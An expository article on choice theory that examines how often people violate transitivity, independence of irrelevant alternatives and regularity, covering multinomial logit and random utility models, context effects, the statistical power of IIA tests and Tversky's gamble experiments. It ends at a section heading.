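# Do people break the axioms of choice often enough to justify richer models of preference?

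## The choice axioms and the models that assume them

Choice theory studies how people pick one option from several, such as a route to work, a brand of coffee or a gamble. Economists, psychologists and marketing researchers record what people picked, fit a model of preference, and use it to predict what those people, or others like them, will pick next. Almost every model rests on axioms, which are rules about how one choice must relate to another. Without them, researchers couldn't use a record of choices between A and B to predict choices from a menu (the set of options on offer on one occasion) that also contains C.

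Since the 1950s, experimenters have collected cases in which people break the axioms. Theorists have responded with richer models, which drop one or more axioms and have more parameters to estimate, but many practitioners still use the simple ones. Whether the richer models are justified depends partly on how often the axioms fail and by how much. It also depends on whether individuals break the axioms themselves, because data pooled from many people can break an axiom even when each person has consistent preferences.

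### Four axioms

Transitivity is the axiom that someone who prefers tea to coffee, and coffee to juice, should prefer tea to juice. In *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, a review of several decades of choice experiments, Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) describe it as a cornerstone of the field because it lets theorists give each option a single number, its utility, and work out every preference by comparing those numbers.

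Several axioms are called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Under the strict version, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 and which economists usually have in mind, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options is the same in every menu that contains both. Suppose a café's customers order soup twice as often as salad, and the owner adds a sandwich to the menu. Under IIA, soup and salad lose orders in the same proportion, so soup still outsells salad two to one.

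Regularity, a weaker axiom than IIA, requires that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already there. The sandwich may take all its buyers from the soup and none from the salad, which would break IIA, but under regularity it cannot increase the salad's sales. A joke often attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser illustrates a violation. Morgenbesser, choosing between apple and blueberry pie, orders apple. When the waitress returns to say there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry.

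The independence axiom applies only to lotteries, which are options that give prizes with known probabilities. It requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Suppose a raffle winner prefers a weekend by the sea to a weekend in the mountains. The organiser now asks her to name a weekend before a coin toss. She gets that weekend if the coin lands heads and a mug if it lands tails. She should still name the sea, since she gets the same mug on tails whichever weekend she names. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, assumes this axiom.

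Breaking such a rule can be reasonable. The economist Amartya Sen imagined a person who, out of politeness, will not take the last apple from a basket but will take one when there are two. Adding the second apple raises the probability of choosing the first, which violates regularity.

### Fixed rankings and choice rates

Transitivity and the independence axiom, as stated above, are rules about one fixed preference, while IIA and regularity are rules about choice probabilities. Probabilities are hard to avoid because people do not choose the same thing every time. Rieskamp and colleagues report that in experiments with pairs of gambles of similar average value, participants typically chose differently on about a quarter of the pairs they saw twice. The economist John Hey had 53 people make the same hundred choices between gambles in five separate sessions, with real money at stake. None of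 them repeated every choice from the first session in the second, and on average they changed 11 percent of their choices.

When choices are this unsteady, a single cycle (tea over coffee, coffee over juice, juice over tea) may be only a slip. Researchers therefore define transitivity in terms of how often one option is chosen over another. Suppose A is chosen over B, and B over C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity then requires that A be chosen over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the rate for A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two rates.

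The gap between the two is wide enough for real data to fall into. Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in a 1992 experiment that the same review describes, compared three gambles with almost identical average payoffs:

- A: a 29 percent chance of $3
- B: a 5 percent chance of $17.50
- C: a 9 percent chance of $9.70

People preferred gamble A to B 59 percent of the time and B to C 72 percent of the time, according to rates that the reviewers derived from judgments of strength of preference. Under strong stochastic transitivity, they should have preferred A to C at least 72 percent of the time, but they did so only 51 percent of the time, just above the 50 percent that weak stochastic transitivity requires. The usual explanation is that B and C have similar odds, so people focus on the prizes, where B looks much better. A and C differ in both odds and prizes, which makes them harder to compare.

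A choice rate can describe one person who answers many times or many people who answer once. In the second case, even weak stochastic transitivity can fail without anyone being inconsistent. Suppose Ana ranks pizza over curry over sushi, Ben ranks curry over sushi over pizza, and Cleo ranks sushi over pizza over curry. By two votes to one in each case, pizza beats curry, curry beats sushi, and sushi beats pizza. The pooled votes form a cycle that no individual ranking contains. A population like this, made up of several consistent preference orders, is called a mixture.

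Any one ranking agrees with at most two of such a cycle's three steps, so in a mixture of rankings the three rates cannot add up to more than 2. A mixture can therefore produce three rates of two-thirds, but not three rates of 75 percent. Theorists call this condition the triangle inequalities. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that, for pairs from a set of three options, some mixture of rankings can produce the data exactly when the data satisfy these inequalities.

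The independence axiom raises a similar difficulty. Mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery brings their values closer, so a person who sometimes makes mistakes may choose the better one less reliably even though her preference has not changed. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) argues that once choices are random, nobody can test the axiom without a model of the randomness.

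### The multinomial logit model

The standard model of choice rates is the multinomial logit, or MNL. It gives each option A one number, u(A), and the probability of choosing A from a menu M is

P(A, M) = exp(u(A)) / S(M),

where S(M) is the sum of exp(u) over all the options in M. If exp(u) is 2 for soup and 1 for salad, soup gets two thirds of the orders. Add a sandwich with a value of 1, and soup gets a half while salad and sandwich get a quarter each. Soup still outsells salad two to one, and it must, because

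P(A, M) / P(B, M) = [exp(u(A)) / S(M)] / [exp(u(B)) / S(M)]

= exp(u(A) − u(B)).

The other options enter only through S(M), which cancels. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) point out in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that MNL is also the only model of choice probabilities that satisfies IIA, so assuming either means assuming both. Psychologists call the same formula the Luce choice rule, neuroscientists call it the softmax function, and for pairs it is the Bradley-Terry model. In applied work, u is often a weighted sum of features such as price and travel time, which lets researchers predict demand for an option that nobody has been offered yet.

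Seshadri and Ugander attribute MNL's popularity to convenience: it is easy to estimate, its predictions have a simple form, and its parameters are easy to interpret. Few people use it because they are convinced that IIA is true. For ten options, MNL has only nine free parameters, since only differences in u matter, while a separate set of choice probabilities for every possible menu of those options takes 4,097. Richer models lie somewhere between the two.

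Whether a data set can expose a failure of IIA depends on which menus it contains. Luce's axiom does not restrict choices from pairs alone, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) explain in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, because no two options appear together in more than one menu, so there is no second ratio to compare. MNL still predicts that odds multiply along a chain of pairs. If people choose tea over coffee two to one, and coffee over juice three to one, they must choose tea over juice six to one, or 86 percent of the time. An observed rate of 75 percent would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but refute the model. Some designs cannot test MNL at all, because if an experimenter compares each of three dishes only with a fourth, the model will fit perfectly whatever the diners choose.

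Even with suitable menus, the test needs a lot of data. Luce roughly estimated that comparing a single ratio between a pair and a triple would take thousands of choices. Seshadri and Ugander proved that, in the worst case, the number of choices needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the combined size of all the menus tested. This lower bound is exponential in the number of options if every possible menu is tested, but grows much more slowly if only pairs are. A small survey that finds no violation of IIA is therefore weak evidence that IIA holds.

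### Random utility models

MNL is one of the random utility models, in which each choice is the best available option under a randomly drawn ranking, and the distribution of rankings does not depend on the menu. The rankings may differ between people, or within one person from day to day. MNL is the special case in which each option's utility is u plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

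Other models in the family relax the assumption that errors are independent. The nested logit model sorts options into groups and allows errors within a group to be correlated. The mixed logit model allows people to put different weights on features such as price or comfort, and under quite general conditions it can approximate any random utility model. Rieskamp and colleagues are lukewarm about this flexibility because, they argue, a researcher can usually make such a model fit a pattern after seeing it but will often struggle to predict the effect of a new option.

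MNL is a special case of the random utility models, which in turn cover only some of the possible patterns of choice. A pattern fits MNL exactly when it satisfies IIA. Every random utility model satisfies regularity, because an option ranked first among four is also ranked first among any three of them that include it. Everyone who chooses it from the larger menu would also choose it from the smaller one, so its share cannot be higher in the larger menu. With three options, regularity is all that a random utility model requires, provided that choice rates are available for every menu. With four or more, there are further conditions, so some patterns satisfy regularity but fit no random utility model. With any number of options, a violation of regularity is enough to rule out every random utility model.

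### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu quickly identified a weakness of MNL in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) credit that review with identifying the model's main shortcoming. Transport researchers later recast his example. In their version, half the commuters in a town drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint.

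Bierlaire, in *Nested logit models*, works through the case in logit. Car and bus take equally long, so they have the same u, and the car's share is one half when one bus is available and one third when two are. IIA requires the car and the red bus to keep equal shares, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option gets a third. The common-sense answer is 50 percent for the car and 25 percent for each bus. A planner who relied on MNL here would expect the number of drivers to fall by a third just because some buses were painted a different color.

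Three types of commuter are enough to produce the common-sense answer. Half of commuters rank the car first, a quarter rank the red bus first, then the blue bus, then the car, and a quarter rank the blue bus first, then the red bus, then the car. Offered only a car and a red bus, they split evenly. Adding the blue bus changes the ratio of car to red bus choices from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA even though no commuter's preferences have changed. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, make the general point that each group in a mixed logit has preferences that don't depend on the rest of the menu, and the violations of IIA appear only in the aggregate.

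Suppose the car's share rises to 60 percent when the blue bus arrives. No mix of commuters with fixed rankings can produce this rise, because everyone who picks the car from three options would also have picked it from two.

| Shares after the blue bus arrives (car / red / blue) | IIA | Regularity | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33 | holds | holds | MNL |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | fails | holds | a random utility model, but not MNL |
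| 60 / 20 / 20 | fails | fails | no random utility model |

The argument assumes that the same mix of people, in the same circumstances, faces both menus. If petrol became cheaper in the week the blue bus started running, the car's share could rise without anyone breaking an axiom. An experimenter can largely rule this out by assigning people to menus at random, but an analyst of market data has to argue that the people and circumstances were similar.

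Any violation of regularity also violates Luce's IIA, as *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* explains, but the reverse does not hold. In MNL, a new option always increases S(M), so every existing share must fall. Psychologists often test a weaker version of IIA that concerns only order. It requires that if A does at least as well as B against C, A also does at least as well as B against D. This version is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity, and a violation of regularity need not violate it, which is why Rieskamp and colleagues treat IIA and regularity as logically unconnected.

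### Three context effects

In a context effect, the other options on the menu change the preference between two of them. Three kinds dominate the literature.

The similarity effect, illustrated by the blue bus example, occurs when a new option takes share mainly from the option it most resembles. It violates IIA but not regularity. In Debreu's original version, a music lover tends to choose a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony over one of a Debussy quartet. When a second recording of the Eighth is added, by the same orchestra under a different conductor, the choices for Beethoven are split between the two recordings, and the Debussy becomes the single most likely choice. This is a thought experiment, but few people find the outcome strange, and it was enough to get econometricians working on random utility models with correlated errors.

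In the compromise effect, an option gains share relative to a rival when a third option makes it the middle of the range. This breaks IIA, but it breaks regularity only if the middle option's own share rises. *Deviations of rational choice* describes a camera experiment by Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson. One group chose between a cheap, basic camera and a mid-priced one, and split about evenly. A second group could also choose an expensive, high-quality camera. About half of that group chose the mid-priced camera, and about a quarter chose each of the others. The ratio of mid-priced to cheap choices doubled, so IIA failed, but neither camera's share rose, so regularity held.

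A random utility model can therefore fit the camera figures, but only with an odd assumption about preferences. Since the middle camera lost no share, the quarter of buyers who chose the expensive one would all have to rank the cheap one second and the middle one last. The shares are approximate and come from two different groups, so the true fraction with this ranking could be smaller. Even so, it is more plausible that the third camera changed how people saw the other two.

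The attraction effect occurs when adding a decoy makes people favour one option (the target) over another (the competitor). The decoy is worse than the target in every respect, but not worse than the competitor in every respect. Rieskamp and colleagues illustrate the effect with laptops. One weighs six pounds and has a 15-inch display, and the other weighs three pounds and has a 13-inch display. The decoy weighs three and a half pounds and has a 13-inch display, so it is heavier than the three-pound laptop but ties with it on display size. Most researchers accept a decoy that ties with the target on one feature and is worse on the other. Hardly anyone has a reason to buy the decoy, but its presence makes the three-pound laptop look better.

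Tversky's experiments in the 1970s established the similarity effect, but Luce could still observe that regularity was the one axiom no data had contradicted. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto contradicted it with the first decoy experiments. A decoy can also produce a shift that violates IIA but not regularity. Suppose the target and competitor start at 50 percent each, and a decoy then takes 10 percent, leaving the target with 48 and the competitor with 42. The target has gained on the competitor, so IIA fails, but regularity holds and a mixture of fixed rankings could still explain the result. Only a target share above 50 percent would violate regularity and so rule out every random utility model.

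## The argument that simple models are enough

Someone who still uses the multinomial logit does not have to deny that decoys work, or that IIA gives the wrong answer about red and blue buses. It is enough to believe that such cases are rare. Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Most of the choices people make satisfy the axioms.
2. A model that assumes the axioms therefore fits most data.
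3. Models that drop an axiom have more parameters, which cost data, computing time and clarity.
4. The simple model should therefore be the default until someone shows that violations are common.

Hardly anyone defends the whole chain in print, but each step has supporters. On transitivity, the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues come close to claiming that most choices satisfy the axiom, and they want evidence beyond reasonable doubt before they give it up. On IIA, a reader of the statistician Paul Allison's post for Statistical Horizons, a statistics seminar company, needed only predicted probabilities from a multinomial logit, but a referee had asked about the assumption. Allison replied that it is irrelevant for predictive modeling. Makur and Singh (2024) argue more cautiously in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* that the Bradley-Terry model can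 be a useful approximation for some data sets, and that researchers need a test to find out which.

Seshadri and Ugander, who do not defend IIA, give the clearest account of why simpler models are the practical default. They observe that models without IIA have almost always had more parameters or been harder to estimate, so researchers need a specific reason to use one. A researcher who cannot reject IIA will naturally fall back on MNL. They add that if the violations seen in small experiments carry over to larger problems, many practitioners are ignoring them.

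### What a richer model costs

MNL is convenient largely because it is easy to fit. Researchers look for the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. This problem is convex, so the likelihood has a single peak, and any routine that keeps climbing will reach it. The fitted weights are also easy to interpret. If u is a weighted sum of fare and travel time, the weight on time divided by the weight on fare is the amount a traveler would pay to save a minute.

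How much complexity a richer model adds depends on the model. The most general random utility model assigns a probability to every possible ranking, and ten options have more than 3.6 million rankings. The Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* presents independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) as the assumption that reduces these probabilities to one utility per option. It also warns that IIA fails in peer review, where someone who has already reviewed two similar papers is less interested in a third.

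There are stages in between. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, propose a context-dependent model that replaces u(A) in the MNL formula with

v(A, M) = the sum of c(A, B) over every other option B in M,

where c(A, B) measures how attractive A is when B is also on offer. For ten options this model has 89 free parameters, which is far closer to MNL's 9 than to the 4,097 of the fully general model.

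Maximizing the likelihood is no harder for the context-dependent model than for MNL, because both likelihoods have a single peak. But the context-dependent model needs more data, and more varied data. Seshadri and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of its estimates that is proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of observed choices. If every menu has the same number of options, no amount of data can identify the parameters, because many different sets of parameters predict the same choices.

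*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for the probit model, in which utilities follow a normal distribution and may be correlated. If all options are equally attractive on average, every pair splits 50-50 whatever the correlations are, so comparisons of pairs cannot reveal them, but choices of the best of three can. A researcher who has only pairs may therefore keep the simple model because the data cannot reveal correlations, even if they exist.

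### What counts as common

Whether a model fits when its axioms are mostly satisfied depends on what a researcher counts. The most obvious measure is the share of people, or of choices, that violate an axiom, but this share can be low because the test is easy to pass. If people choose between each pair of three options, their answers can form eight patterns, and only two of these are cycles. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer will look transitive three times out of four, so a pass rate of 80 percent is only slightly better than chance.

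No single choice can violate IIA, because IIA is a rule about ratios, but researchers can count the data sets or questions that violate it. *On the Relevance of Irrelevant Alternatives* does this for a variety of data sets, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite it as evidence that many of them violate IIA. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) found violations to be prevalent even in randomly generated survey questions, which suggests that they don't occur mainly where experimenters look for them. Further experiments ruled out a mixture of different kinds of people as the cause. However, respondents in these surveys judged which items were similar, not which they preferred.

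A statistical test alone doesn't show how large a violation is. *Penalized GMM Framework for Inference on Functionals of Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimators* (2026) tests IIA on the market shares of products. Under IIA, a product's share relative to the share of people who buy nothing should depend on its own price and features, and not on how closely its rivals resemble it. The resemblance mattered, with an F-statistic of 68.5 and a p-value below 0.0001. IIA almost certainly fails in this market, but a retailer can't tell from these figures whether a forecast that assumes IIA would be wrong by one percent or by forty for a new product.

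A large violation may also cost the chooser almost nothing. The three gambles that led people to break strong stochastic transitivity in the experiment by Mellers and colleagues were worth 87, 87.5 and 87.3 cents on average. A participant who always picked the worst of them would have lost half a cent per choice, assuming she cared only about average winnings. Conversely, a small violation can be expensive. If a decoy leads one saver in fifty to pick a pension plan that costs $20,000 more over a lifetime, the average loss is $400 per saver.

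Finally, researchers can measure the loss in held-out prediction, which is how much worse the simple model predicts choices that they did not use to fit it. This loss depends on which choices they hold out. Take the commuters who split 50-25-25 between the car, the red bus and the blue bus, and suppose the blue bus breaks down on one day in a hundred. MNL, fitted to the ordinary days, predicts the shares on those days exactly. On breakdown days it predicts that 67 percent will drive, but only 50 percent do. The error averages less than 0.2 percentage points over the year, but it is 17 points on the breakdown days, when the planner needs the forecast.

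Allison's reply was therefore reasonable for a reader who wanted probabilities for the same menu that produced the data. But Seshadri and colleagues warn that a model that wrongly assumes IIA could make very wrong predictions for a new menu. How often violations occur therefore doesn't determine whether the simple model predicts well enough or makes serious errors.

### Menus that never change

Choices recorded from a single menu always satisfy IIA. Suppose a canteen serves curry, soup and salad every day, and of 1,000 diners 800 take the curry, 100 the soup and 100 the salad. MNL fits these shares exactly with exp(u) values of 8, 1 and 1. If the curry is then removed, MNL predicts that 500 diners will take soup and 500 salad. But if everyone who chose curry likes soup second best, 900 will take soup and 100 salad. The records from the full menu are the same in both cases, so they give no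 reason to prefer 500 over 900. Seshadri and colleagues use the same shares to show that their context-dependent model can match them alongside any pairwise choice rates.

Many real data sets resemble the canteen. In the 1992 American presidential election, Ross Perot was on the ballot in all 50 states. The usual tests of IIA drop everyone who voted for Perot, refit the model to the rest, and check whether the estimates for Bill Clinton against George Bush change. Allison long doubted that this could work, because the remaining voters could also have chosen Perot.

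After running simulations, Allison partly relented. The comparison can expose a wrong model, but only if the model restricts how voters' characteristics affect their choices, for instance by assuming that each extra year of age shifts the log odds by the same amount. If the only predictor is a category such as region, the two sets of estimates are always the same, so no test is possible. Rouwendal (2017), in *Specification Tests for The Multinomial Logit Model Revisited*, goes further and argues that such tests provide information only about errors in the systematic part of utility, not about IIA. On either view, a rejection may just mean that the model misspecified the effect of age.

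Some voters do face two menus. *Survey Statistics* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2026) describes two-round elections, in which people choose from the full list of candidates and then from two. Researchers can compare the ratios from each round, although opinions may also shift between rounds.

### How many choices a test needs

Even with varied menus, a large violation can go undetected in a small sample. Suppose a new sandwich takes a quarter of the orders at the café where soup outsells salad two to one, and cuts that ratio to 1.5 to one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level, the owner needs about 950 orders from each menu. If the ratio falls only to 1.8 to one, she needs about 7,300 from each. Luce's rough estimate that thousands of choices are needed was about right.

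That is for one ratio. IIA covers every ratio in every menu, and the square-root bound that Seshadri and Ugander proved is for a test that must guard against all possible violations. It depends on d, the sum of the menu sizes, which is 6 for three pairs and 9 once the triple is added. It also depends on δ, the smallest violation that the researcher wants to detect. They measure δ as a total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. In the worst case, the number of choices must grow at least in proportion to

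√d / δ²,

apart from factors that depend on how the menus overlap.

The proof uses violations that are hard to detect. People who choose every option on a menu equally often satisfy IIA. If instead A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 55 percent of the time, their choices violate it. But each option still wins half of its contests overall, so MNL gives all three the same utility, and the violation shows up only in the separate pairs. With nine options, the 36 pairs divide into 12 such triangles, and each can cycle in either direction, which makes 4,096 different violations. The researcher has to distinguish evenly split data from all of these without knowing which one to look for.

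For n options, d is about n × 2^(n−1) if every possible menu counts, but only n(n−1) if just pairs count. Going from 10 options to 20 therefore multiplies √d by about 45 in the first case and about 2 in the second. Seshadri and Ugander call the general test hopelessly intractable for large collections of options, but they are more hopeful about tests that cover only the menus a researcher cares about. In a football league, for example, those menus are all pairs, because every match is between two teams.

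These are lower bounds, so they don't guarantee that any test can work with so little data. For pairs, Makur and Singh provide a test that works with a small, fixed number of comparisons per pair. The smallest departure from Bradley-Terry that it can reliably detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of options, so quadrupling the options halves it. Seshadri and Ugander point out that if violations occur only in menus that never appear in the data, any test's worst-case error is that of a random guess.

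### The record of the standard tests

Daniel McFadden, William Tye and Kenneth Train proposed the first formal tests of IIA in 1977, and these turned out to be biased even in large samples. The test that Jerry Hausman and McFadden published in 1984 became the usual choice. It drops one or more options, along with everyone who chose them, and refits the model. The test statistic is

H = g′V⁻¹g,

where g is the list of differences between the new and old estimates and V is an estimate of their variance. A large H counts against IIA. Since H is in effect a sum of squares, it should never be negative.

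Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, found 433 results of the test in 276 studies published between 1984 and early 2010. Of the test statistics those studies reported, 16.2 percent were negative. Hausman and McFadden had suggested that a negative value could count as support for IIA, and most researchers interpreted it that way.

Vijverberg traces the problem to V. Researchers usually calculate it by subtracting one variance estimate from another, and nothing ensures that the result is a valid variance. When it isn't, a large gap between the two sets of estimates can produce an H that is large and positive, large and negative, or small. Positive values can also mislead. In Vijverberg's simulations, the distribution that researchers use to judge H was a poor approximation even with 100,000 observations, and many of the 276 studies may have drawn the wrong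 conclusion in either direction. A better estimate of V, which Hausman and McFadden mentioned only briefly, largely fixes the problem, but hardly anyone uses it.

Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, simulated the three most commonly discussed tests of IIA. Their results fit an older impression that the tests often reject IIA when the options seem distinct and often fail to reject it when the options are close substitutes, which is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the red bus and blue bus example. Cheng and Long conclude that tests that drop options are "unsatisfactory for applied work."

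Fok and Paap (2019), in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, measured both kinds of error by simulating choices among four options from models they specified. They compared the Hausman-McFadden test, a test by Kenneth Small and Cheng Hsiao, and their own test based on pairs of options. The Small-Hsiao test also splits the sample at random, so its result can depend on the split. Under MNL, a single set of utilities must explain the choices within all six pairs, which gives more equations than unknowns, and Fok and Paap's test checks whether the equations agree. The table shows how often each test rejected MNL at the 5 percent level. For the mixed and nested logit, Fok and Paap corrected these rates for each test's false alarm rate.

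| Source of the choices | Number of choices | Hausman-McFadden | Small-Hsiao | Fok and Paap, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNL (IIA holds) | 1,000 | 15% | 6% | 5% |
| MNL (IIA holds) | 10,000 | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed logit (IIA fails) | 1,000 | 7% | 5% | 16% |
| Mixed logit (IIA fails) | 10,000 | 49% | 15% | 66% |
| Nested logit (IIA fails) | 1,000 | 25% | 10% | 80% |
| Nested logit (IIA fails) | 10,000 | 81% | 42% | 97% |

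With 1,000 choices from a mixed logit, the Hausman-McFadden test does barely better than chance, and even the best of the three tests misses the violation of IIA five times out of six. A survey of 1,000 respondents is a decent size, so many published results in favor of IIA are probably very weak evidence for it.

Another approach is to fit a richer model alongside MNL and test whether it fits significantly better. In simulations by Seshadri and colleagues, a comparison with the context-dependent model rejected IIA slightly less than 5 percent of the time when it held, and the vast majority of the time when it didn't, even in medium-sized data sets. A comparison with the fully general model rejected IIA far too often when it held. People who prefer MNL because it is easier to estimate would still have to estimate a richer model to run this test.

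### When a test does not reject IIA

Suppose the café owner collects 300 orders from each menu. Soup outsells salad exactly two to one on both, and a quarter of the orders from the second menu are for sandwiches. No sensible test will reject IIA, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the sandwich's effect on the ratio of soup to salad runs from a 31 percent decrease to a 44 percent increase. She can rule out only changes larger than these, and only for this sandwich, not for another addition such as a pizza.

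The result does give her some reason to keep using MNL. Seshadri and Ugander note that researchers can often test a property with far fewer observations than they would need to estimate the full set of probabilities. A researcher with too little data to detect a violation will therefore usually have too little to estimate a separate effect for every menu, and a slightly false model with few parameters can then predict better than a true one with many. This defense is weaker against models that add only a few parameters, because they need less data to predict as well as MNL.

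It also defends MNL as a tool, and offers no evidence that most choices satisfy IIA. To support that claim, a researcher would have to vary the menus, collect enough choices to detect a violation large enough to matter, and still find none. With millions of sales records, even a trivial violation will be statistically significant, so rejecting IIA doesn't show that the violation matters. Whether or not a test rejects IIA, it is more informative to estimate how far the ratios of choice probabilities move between menus, with a margin of error, and to compare how well the two models predict choices from menus not used to fit them.

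## Choices between gambles: intransitive preference or noise?

Transitivity is easier to test than IIA, because an experimenter needs only pairs of options and can give the same person the same pairs many times. Psychologists have done this with small gambles since the 1960s and have found that people sometimes choose in a cycle. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) describe how hard it has been to decide whether such cycles are "true violations" of transitivity or the result of "random errors."

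### Tversky's five gambles

The best-known evidence comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky set out to produce cycles he could predict in advance, using five gambles that each paid either a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
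| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each gamble's chance of winning as a slice of a wheel, and the slices for neighboring gambles differed by only 15 degrees. Tversky suspected that some people would ignore so small a difference and take the bigger prize. He had in mind a rule called a lexicographic semiorder, under which a person chooses the gamble with the better chance of winning if the chances differ by more than some threshold, and otherwise chooses the one with the bigger prize.

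Suppose the threshold is 2/24. Someone who follows the rule picks A over B, which are one step apart, and B over D, which are two steps apart. But A and D are three steps apart, so she picks D over A and completes a cycle. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) point out in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* that the threshold determines which gambles form cycles. At 1/24, three neighboring gambles such as A, B and C form a cycle. At 3/24, every cycle includes both A and E.

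Tversky used a pretest to select his participants, so they were not a random sample (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024, *Violations of transitive preference*). Eighteen students chose three times between each pair of neighboring gambles and three times between A and E. Tversky kept the eight who mostly chose the bigger prize between neighbors but the better chance of winning between A and E. Those eight then chose 20 times from each of the ten pairs over five weekly sessions. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

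By Tversky's calculations, five of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity. Participant 1, for example, chose A over B 75 percent of the time, B over C 85 percent, C over D 80 percent and D over E 85 percent, but A over E only 15 percent.

### How transitive preferences can produce cycles

Mistakes can produce cycles. Suppose a student truly ranks A first, B second and C third, but picks the wrong gamble in one choice out of ten. She shows the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A if she gets the first two pairs right and the third wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1 percent. She shows the reverse cycle if she gets only the third pair right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9 percent. In total, 9 percent of her triples form a cycle. With an error rate of 20 percent, 16 percent do.

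These mistakes also produce one cycle nine times as often as the other. A person with transitive preferences who makes mistakes can show the predicted cycle more often than its reverse, a pattern that several research teams have treated as evidence of intransitive preferences.

Repetition largely removes this problem. If the student faces the same pair 20 times, the chance that she picks the wrong gamble more than half the time is less than one in a million. Occasional mistakes therefore cannot explain the choices of Tversky's participant 1. But a person's ranking may also change from one occasion to the next.

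Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate this with a graduate student who meets his advisor three times a week and always offers her two of three places. Two thirds of the time she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center. She turns out to be picking whichever is closer to the room where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day:

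- Monday: alumni center, library, coffee shop
- Wednesday: library, coffee shop, alumni center
- Friday: coffee shop, alumni center, library

She is a mixture in one person and, like Ana, Ben and Cleo together, she violates weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test the triangle inequality instead, which caps the three rates around a cycle at a total of 2. If p(a,b) is the rate at which someone chooses a over b, this means that for any three options

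p(a,b) + p(b,c) − p(a,c) ≤ 1.

The advisor's rates give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1, so she passes.

A second advisor chooses the alumni center over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70 percent. He satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but his first two rates minus the third give 1.1, and no mixture of rankings can give more than 1. At most 10 percent of his rankings could put the library above the alumni center, and at most 10 percent could put the coffee shop above the library. At least 80 percent would therefore have to put the alumni center above the coffee shop, but he chooses it only 70 percent of the time.

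### Tests of the triangle inequality

Tversky's participant 1 chose A over C 70 percent of the time and C over E 60 percent, but A over E only 15 percent. The first two rates added together, minus the third, give 1.15, which is above the triangle inequality's limit of 1. Five gambles have 20 such inequalities, and this participant broke six. But each rate is based on only 20 choices, so someone whose true rates satisfy every inequality could break a few by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.34 for participant 1, which is not significant. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly, and another was borderline.

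Tversky's original test also had an error, which Iverson and Falmagne found in 1985. After correcting it, they could confirm only one of his five violations of weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still cited Tversky as having demonstrated intransitivity or some other failure of rational choice. Using more accurate methods, Ranyard and colleagues now find significant violations in three of the eight participants.

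Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment without a pretest. Eighteen undergraduates chose 20 times from every pair in each of three sets of five gambles. One set was Tversky's, with the prizes in 2007 dollars. In another, every gamble had the same average payoff, and in the third the prizes were goods such as movie rentals and coffee. The researchers mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember. In each of the two cash sets, 17 of the 18 participants made choices consistent with a mixture of rankings, and in the third set all 18 did.

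At the 5 percent significance level, 54 tests should produce two or three failures by chance, and these produced two. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences. However, both failures came from the same person, on the two cash tests, each with a p-value below 0.01. If the tests are independent, fewer than one in 500 experiments with 18 transitive people would include someone with two such results. So at least one of the 18 was probably not choosing from a mixture of rankings.

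The other 17 did not necessarily have transitive preferences. In simulations, the test detected 77 percent of violations drawn at random, but many of those were large. A person could always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but make a mistake in one choice out of three. She would choose at the same rates as the first advisor, and would pass the test.

### Birnbaum's objection

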